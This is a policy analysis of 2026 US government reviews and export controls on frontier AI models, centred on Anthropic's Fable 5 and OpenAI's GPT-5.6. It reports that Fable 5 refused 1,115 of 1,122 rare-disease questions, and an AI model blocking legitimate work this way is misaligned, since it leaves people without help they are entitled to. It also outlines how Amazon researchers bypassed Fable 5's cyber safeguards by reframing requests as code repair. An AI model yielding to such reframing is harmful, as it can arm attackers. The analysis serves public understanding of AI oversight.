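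Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that the power to choose partners lets officials pick winners and losers, but they think this drawback is acceptable. They argue that without an order, the government would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that vary from case to case. They add that a serious AI-enabled attack would then force the White House to improvise under pressure, and probably to overreach. This is a persuasive argument for having written rules but a weaker defence of these rules, because the order leaves the choice of partners almost as open to case-by-case bargaining as before.

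### What "voluntary" covers

Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. On the day of the signing, the White House said on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" and that such oversight would be overreach and would chill free speech and innovation.

The developers most affected welcomed the order. Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI" and said it looked forward to helping the White House carry it out. OpenAI also described it as an important step, and its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions", with technical expertise and broad input. Google also responded positively. The three companies gave up little by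 supporting the order, since they already had testing agreements with CAISI, and CSIS doubted that it would change how developers dealt with the government in practice.

Chilukuri objects to the voluntary design. He accepts that it can work for a time, but thinks it untenable to let companies that build the equivalent of cyber weapons decide whether to consult the government first. Agencies could start a voluntary review at once, whereas a mandate would have meant waiting for Congress. But a voluntary review covers only developers willing to take part, and they may not be the ones whose models most need it.

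Developers also get less protection from the text than section 3(c) suggests. The clause prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licensing system, but does not forbid them to restrict a model under some other law. Section 5(a) preserves departments' existing powers. Under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States. A developer that disputed its designation, or an organisation that the government kept off a list of partners, would need some other legal basis to sue. So would a developer whose confidential model details leaked from a federal system, because the order's promises of confidentiality depend on the framework or contract that puts them into effect.

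On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those existing powers, export control, against Anthropic.

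## The export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Although the Commerce Department acted three days after Claude Fable 5 went on public sale, its order changed how developers treat review before release. Anthropic says it had let officials test the model's safeguards in advance, but the model was still withdrawn. Other developers could conclude that they needed the government's clear agreement before a launch, not just its silence.

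### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer because the partners used it to look for flaws in their own systems.

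Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that, according to a source close to Anthropic, the company had notified officials of the launch several times and they did not object. A person close to Anthropic went further and told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

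Officials had already begun to distrust Anthropic over who was getting Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

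In the week of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

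Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no details. President Trump approved restricting the models, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

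At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees.

Lutnick had not barred Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone. The R Street Institute points out that people sign up for such a service with an email address, are not asked their nationality, and can easily disguise their location. Even a check at sign-up would have missed some foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that companies build models into internal tools, where a foreign employee may use one without logging in directly.

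### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He had decided that safeguards were now good enough for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He exempted the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained under the controls.

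The government let the less protected model return first. That makes sense if its main worry was who could use the model, because officials could vet a list of organisations but not the general public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. The next day Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide, but it restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organisations and was still consulting the government about the rest. Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

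### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department controls exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally makes new rules by publishing them and inviting comments. But it can also privately notify a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that certain exports require a licence with immediate effect.

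BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the letters usually concern specific customers that may be involved in weapons programmes. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign customer.

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". The rule treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a U.S. citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so an engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa counts.

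Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second is a BIS regulation that allows a licence requirement when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities give a factual basis for worrying about this risk. But the law firm knows of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, as the letter did.

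There is also a question of whether using a hosted model exports anything. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what such an order might control:

- The model's weights (its parameters) fit export law best. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom it might need to fix the safeguards.
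- Some of the model's answers might count as technology, because the regulations include information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. To justify blocking all access on that ground, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers.
- Access to the running model is the broadest possibility and has the weakest support.

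In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had interpreted the export rules more narrowly, treating remote use of cloud software as outside them when no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the rules, which would probably have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release,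 it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". An order limited to the model's weights, or to users in the listed countries, would have been much easier to defend.

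### The government's reasons

In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he gave no supporting facts. David Sacks, who still advised the administration, gave the fullest explanation. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls when Amodei refused. Sacks also denied that the controls were connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2026).

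Other officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. One said in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) that the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

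This criticism is partly fair, since Anthropic could have suspended Fable 5 for a few days while it investigated. But it could hardly have fixed the problem in 90 minutes. It announced a new safeguard 18 days later. Anthropic also said the government had given it only verbal evidence for withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

An administration official gave Axios another reason, saying that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first so that it could make sure its own defences were ready. That concern has little to do with the jailbreak, because repairing a faulty safeguard would not remove the reason to delay a model too powerful for the country's defences.

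In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic claims that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both claims could be true if CAISI thought the underlying model's dangers outweighed its good safeguards, but outsiders can't tell without seeing CAISI's assessment.

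### What Amazon's researchers found

Most of what is publicly known about Amazon's report comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, who received a copy from Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when asked to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work that a developer could not block without making the model worse at fixing software.

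Anthropic adds that, in one case, Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. This may not contradict Moussouris, because a script that tests a fix often has to attack the original flaw. Defenders and officials can therefore disagree about whether the same code is a security test or a weapon.

Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, and every model tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

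This account comes from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Moussouris supports the account and says that Anthropic is not paying her, according to an article in *The Atlantic* that Willison (2026) quotes. She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report.

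Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their argument that other commercial and open-source models could reproduce the findings. Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of what security tools could already do than of what Amazon found.

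Anthropic's tests, if accurate, address only part of the government's concern. They suggest that the outputs in Amazon's report would have given an attacker nothing new, but they do not show what a more persistent attacker could have obtained by similar means. Anthropic's best evidence on that question is that testers, including the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

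According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. No developer is known to have built such safeguards. Anthropic argues in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases if the government applied that standard to every developer. This seems right, since the British institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

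### The price of a stricter filter

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, so it gives little indication of how well the classifier would block new ones. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

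The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic has not said how many more. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that a small misjudgement is less likely to let a dangerous one through. It calls this a safety margin, and Fable 5 already had a larger one than any earlier Anthropic model.

A very cautious filter can make a capable model almost useless for legitimate work. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), an independent study, found that Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 questions in RareBench, a test of diagnosing rare diseases. Anthropic's documentation said that Opus 4.8 would answer blocked questions, but in this study it answered none of the 1,945 that Fable 5 refused across all the tests. Biomedical safeguards caused these refusals, so the results do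 not measure the effect of the new cyber classifier.

Fable 5 may be a worse tool for cybersecurity defenders as a result. If Moussouris is right about Amazon's report, Anthropic changed the model to stop people from using it to repair software.

### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious the jailbreak was. On 30 June Anthropic said it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria, two about what an attacker gains and two about how quickly the jailbreak could cause harm.

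| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | It significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It helps with only a narrow set of tasks | It works for many targets or methods of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already widely known online |

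Amazon's technique would probably get mixed scores. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the capability gain is low. The technique would score lower on ease of weaponisation because it requires manual steps, but it might score high on discoverability because asking a model to repair code is an obvious thing to try. The outcome would depend on how much each criterion counts and who does the scoring, and Anthropic's outline specifies neither. Anthropic promises immediate action only against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks.

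Under the first criterion, a jailbreak's capability gain falls as other models catch up, even if it is just as useful to an attacker as before. This is reasonable when deciding whether to withdraw a single model, since attackers could switch to another. But a government that relied on the scale might see scores fall while the overall danger grew.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government on 30 June:

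- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated agencies expanded early access to the models and their safeguards. The agencies can test both before a broad release, with Anthropic's technical staff working alongside them.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share its new safeguards for testing. It will also hand over its threat reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the June executive order created.
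- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

It also announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and a programme on HackerOne, where outside researchers can submit jailbreaks they find.

Much of this extends work Anthropic was already doing with the government. But Lutnick had made cooperation on future models part of the agreement that ended the controls, and he could reimpose them, so the company would be taking a considerable risk if it stopped cooperating. Anthropic's commitments also lack the executive order's 30-day limit on early access.

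In July, Kessler told the House committee that other companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. Someone familiar with the matter had already described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on the same day that Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to some partners.

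### Notice, reasons, equal treatment and appeal

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. It complained that the order met none of those conditions.

Anthropic says it had 90 minutes' notice before the deadline and its customers had none. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) argues that the government can have a hosted American model withdrawn at any time, usually leaving customers with no remedy under their contracts. Anthropic also could not have looked up what kind of jailbreak would lead to a withdrawal. The testing process in the executive order did not yet exist, as the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out, and the order gave Commerce only a consultative role.

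An emergency can justify short notice. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a sweeping suspension as the cautious choice, because officials can stop a possible export first and judge the technical merits later. This is a serious argument, since an attacker might need only hours to find a valuable flaw, but it justifies only a short suspension followed by a prompt judgement on the evidence. Anthropic instead faced 18 days of controls on Fable 5 and a negotiated settlement.

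The public learned the letter's contents only because reporters obtained it. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have published the nature of the threat, the steps needed to end it and the likelihood that other models had the same problem. It could have done so without describing the jailbreak. For the longer term, Mayer Brown notes that BIS could put such models in a public category of temporary controls once it had identified the technical features that concerned it, so that every developer would know the threshold.

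Commerce imposed the controls on Anthropic alone. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. That reason is consistent if the problem was the underlying model's power, but much weaker if the problem was Amazon's jailbreak, because the other models could produce the same results. Senator Mark Warner, who wants Congress to create a system for testing and approving frontier models, questioned whether national security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth strengthened that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

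Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but applications would go to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments also review licence applications. Kessler testified that none of them has to sign off on an is-informed letter, so Commerce could impose the licence requirement without their approval.

Anthropic negotiated rather than suing. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, went to court on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at Commerce under George W. Bush, welcomed their removal but called the administration's approach "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Negotiation restored the models sooner than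 a long lawsuit might have, but it left the next developer without a ruling on whether Commerce had the power to withdraw them.

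## The government-approved preview of GPT-5.6

In the last week of June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to hold back the public launch of GPT-5.6 and give the model only to customers officials had approved. OpenAI agreed, although no law or published rule required it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

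### From the request to the launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The company was working with the administration on the release before Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

Two White House offices made the request, the National Cyber Director's office and the office that advises the president on science and technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the export order against Anthropic, then got involved. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report that he called Altman after OpenAI had told senior officials how it would limit the release. He warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. Axios reports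 that the two men spoke on Wednesday 24 June and cites a source who said Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

Altman told his staff about the limited preview in a memo the same day, Thursday. He wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" and that he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later", according to The Information.

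The preview opened on Friday 26 June to about 20 companies. It covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-priced version; and Luna, the cheapest. The companies could use them through OpenAI's developer interface (API) or its coding tool, Codex, but not in ChatGPT.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source confirmed to Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch (*Scoop*). OpenAI announced the launch date that night and said it was already "expanding preview access globally" (Engadget, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*). OpenAI released the models to the public on Thursday 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

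The request may have delayed the launch by less than that. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to have human testers attack the model for two more weeks before the launch. OpenAI might have run these tests even without the request, or it might have planned them to fit the delay.

The sequence also differed from the one in the June executive order, which puts the government's review before trusted partners get access and sets out no further review afterward. With GPT-5.6, officials saw the model's abilities for about a month, and CAISI then tested it while the partners were using it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* concludes that the case went further than the order's voluntary check and became a "government-managed access list".

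### How a customer got approval

According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said in a briefing on 26 June that the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it. They said they could not share details of how the White House approved anyone.

OpenAI's public wording was softer. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that OpenAI only told officials who they were. Altman's memo to his staff is probably more reliable, because he had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own employees.

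Outsiders could not see which office approved customers, what would disqualify one or whether officials had turned anyone down. OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers when the preview opened, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), published in The Journal. Anthropic had disclosed more in April, when it chose its own partners for Mythos Preview and named eleven of them.

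Officials may have good reasons to keep some of this secret. For example, they may know from intelligence that a company has ties to a foreign government, and be unable to say so without revealing how they found out. That would justify withholding the reason for a particular rejection, but not the general criteria or the number of approved customers in each industry.

The choice of customers mattered for security and for competition. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also get versions of the models with relaxed safeguards, so an unwise approval might have given a more dangerous tool to someone who would misuse it. An approved software company had up to two weeks with a better model than its competitors could buy.

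Some people may have lost a model they were already using. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) collected launch-day reactions, including one from an executive who said he had been testing GPT-5.6 for months. Another, Theo Browne of T3 Chat, mentioned a period when "we lost access". He gave no date or reason in the quoted post, so the government's list may not have been the cause.

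OpenAI hoped to add customers in the following week, including some outside the United States. It is unclear how many it added before 7 July, because reports of the clearance still put the number of customers at about 20.

### Why officials intervened, and why they stopped

The administration did not publish its reasons for the request. Axios' source said the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure companies had adequate safeguards for models that powerful. A CNN story carried by Hiru News reports that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that officials worried more broadly that foreign militaries or intelligence services could exploit the software flaws such models find.

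OpenAI's own tests give this comparison some support. On ExploitBench, which tests skill in exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated Sol below "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in the Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities.

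If capability was the reason, the administration was at least holding OpenAI and Anthropic to a similar standard. But the response to another OpenAI model is hard to reconcile with that explanation. On 22 June, four days before the preview, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the model rivalled Mythos's capabilities yet met far less political resistance. Officials may have worried less about it because OpenAI was offering it as part of its work with security companies and researchers.

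The restrictions covered Terra and Luna as well as Sol, although OpenAI says Terra performs comparably to GPT-5.5, an existing model. Officials could have pointed to OpenAI's tests, in which even the smaller models got much better at cyber tasks when given more time to reason. But without a published explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether officials assessed each model or held back the whole family without doing so.

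The reasons for clearance are also unclear. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with officials but did not say what they were (Smillie (2026), *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). By his account, federal reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve, and the officials involved included Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross (Quartz (2026)).

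The model's system cards offer a possible clue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on launch day in July, says that the company was taking a "more conservative approach" and that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. The blogger thezvi's list of the June preview card's main points, in *GPT-5.6*, does not include this. The July card also warns that the safeguards could interfere with harmless users, who could retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

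Officials may have asked for those stricter safeguards, as they had with Fable 5. But OpenAI does not link them to the review, and it compares them with the safeguards on earlier models, not those on the preview version, so they may have been just as strict on 26 June. Neither OpenAI nor the government has given the public a way to confirm whether the review improved safety.

### OpenAI's two statements

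In its post of 26 June, OpenAI said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. It also wrote that a government process of this kind should not become "the long-term default". It objected that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

These statements are consistent, since a company can go along with a request once and still think it would make a bad rule. Altman had also told his staff that he had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI gives a separate reason for a phased release, which is that benchmarks cannot capture every way a model might be used. Some kind of staged release might therefore have happened without the request, though OpenAI had not expected officials to approve every customer.

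To explain why it complied, OpenAI called the limited preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Launching to everyone on 26 June would have made the model broadly available sooner, so this explanation makes sense only if OpenAI expected a public launch to go wrong in some way, perhaps through a dispute with officials, a forced withdrawal or a worse deal under the coming framework. The company did not say which, and it did not reply when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had complied.

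### What "voluntary" meant

OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Roytburg and Nolan. OpenAI had also said that it received a green light from the government's leadership. After reports that OpenAI had a green light, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

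Formally, the request was much weaker than the export order, which the government could enforce. No published document required OpenAI to comply, and nobody is known to have stated a penalty for refusing.

But the lack of a document also made the request harder to challenge. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, one of the company's customers could ask a court to set the order aside. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in June could not point to an official decision excluding it, and might not have known whether officials had rejected it or OpenAI had never put it on the list. Courts can sometimes act against informal pressure, but a plaintiff must first show what officials said and did.

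Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was not facing a threat. According to Digital Today, The Information reported on 13 June that the White House had no plan to extend the export controls to other AI companies. But the same account quotes an official who attributed the controls to Anthropic's refusal to fix vulnerabilities. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it was safe as long as it did not refuse. When OpenAI made its decision, Fable 5 had been offline for about two weeks, and Altman was speaking by phone with the man who had signed the order against it.

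By one standard, a request is voluntary if refusing it would leave a company no worse off than if nobody had asked. The first request, from the two White House offices, may have been fairly voluntary in this sense. Officials reportedly raised no objection before the launch of Fable 5, yet Anthropic still had to withdraw it. OpenAI would have faced a similar risk if it had launched GPT-5.6 without hearing from anyone, so the company may have learned from the request how to reduce that risk.

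After Lutnick called and warned OpenAI to wait for more agencies, a public launch would have meant defying the official best placed to stop it. That would probably have put the company in more danger than launching if he had never called. Lutnick did not need to mention export controls for Altman to think of them, and he may not have intended a threat. OpenAI could still refuse to wait, but it could not expect officials to treat a refusal as an ordinary business decision.

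The administration could have made refusal more realistic by putting the request in writing, with an end date and the name of the office responsible, and by promising not to restrict the model merely because OpenAI declined. The executive order contains no such promise. Officials could have made one and still acted on evidence that the model was dangerous.

Altman afterwards described the experience as a "collaborative back and forth", called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" and said testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He had reasons to be polite, since OpenAI would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model and, according to Quartz, was still discussing a possible government stake in the company.

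By his own three standards, the preview did best on speed. The review took thirteen days, which is short for a major model, although it followed a month of talks. The process seemed hard to understand, since OpenAI's executives could not explain how officials approved their customers, and nobody outside could judge whether it was fair. Altman expected the next launch to go more smoothly because, as he put it, "we understand it". OpenAI had learned how the process worked in private meetings, and a developer preparing its first model of this kind had no published rules to learn from.

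## The unpublished review framework of August 2026

By the end of July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each negotiated privately with officials over how to release a powerful model to the public. The June executive order required the administration to set up a voluntary framework for such dealings by 1 August. A White House official said the administration had met that deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but it chose not to publish the text. The official said that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

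### The reported terms

On 4 August, officials went over the framework with invited companies at the White House. The companies included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only companies taking part in the process will get the details.

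Most of the known terms therefore come from anonymous sources briefed on the meetings. A few come from the June order or from the government's 30 October letter to a group suing for the text. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), published by the little-known news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the letter. The table marks a term as official if it comes from the order or the letter, leaked if it comes from anonymous sources, and inferred if nobody has reported it directly.

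| Matter | Term | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | Official, via Bot Mutiny |
| Government access | Up to 30 days | Official (June order) |
| Cyber threshold | Classified | Official (June order) |
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Leaked to Axios |
| Open-weight models | Exempt | Leaked to Axios |
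| Storage | High-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses the model | Leaked to Axios |
| Employees | Limited access during the review | Leaked to Axios |
| Version reviewed | As close as possible to the one for release | Leaked to Axios |
| Reviewers | Officials from several offices | Leaked to Axios |
| Developer's own use | Possibly restricted during the review | Inferred from the limit on employees |
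| Legal basis | The June order and the developer's consent | Inferred from the government's list of records |

The leaked definition of a covered model seems wider than the order's, since "national security risks" could include the biological dangers that the order leaves out. But Axios' sources said that neither this phrase nor "state-of-the-art" is clearly defined, so a developer could not tell from the wording whether its model is covered. Officials apparently mean to review only the best American products. Semafor's *View* relays a Politico report that the vetting would exempt cheaper AI software. Under that exemption, officials would probably not have held back Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, in June.

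The exemption for open-weight models is harder to justify, because nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published. It may do little harm while open models trail closed ones by several months, because officials would usually have seen the same capabilities in a closed model first. But if an American company published the weights of the leading model, the exemption would cover the release that most needed a review.

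The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told the industry they were considering whether to add open-weight models to the framework. The current text may also allow a review of open models before release, since Axios paraphrases it as saying that nothing in the framework restricts them "once they've been released".

Axios does not specify whose employees would have limited access. The order asked for rules on insider risk while the government has a model, so the limit may apply to officials and contractors. If it applies to the developer's staff, it would partly close a gap in the order, which does not cover models that a company uses only internally. It would also disrupt the developer's work, since engineers might have to go a month without a model they already relied on.

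The request for nearly finished models has a cost too, because it leaves little time before the launch to repair anything the reviewers find.

### What outsiders cannot find out

De Mooy (2026) accepts in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. She judges the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer basic questions about how it works. Most of them have to guess because the text is unpublished.

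De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether officials will want to review the model. A published screen, such as a threshold for the computing power used in training, could identify models that deserve a closer look. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but a developer can stay just under the threshold, and further training that uses little computing power can make a model much more capable. She would therefore use the screen only to decide which models to test, and would judge how dangerous they are from the test results.

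The order's 30-day period does not settle how long a review can last. De Mooy points to the GPT-5.6 preview as evidence that nobody has defined when the period starts, when officials may extend it or what happens when it ends. She proposes that a model's release should go ahead by default when the period ends, and that officials who want to restrict it for longer must cite a law and state their reasons. This would push the government to staff its reviews properly, but it might also tempt officials who were behind schedule to use export controls.

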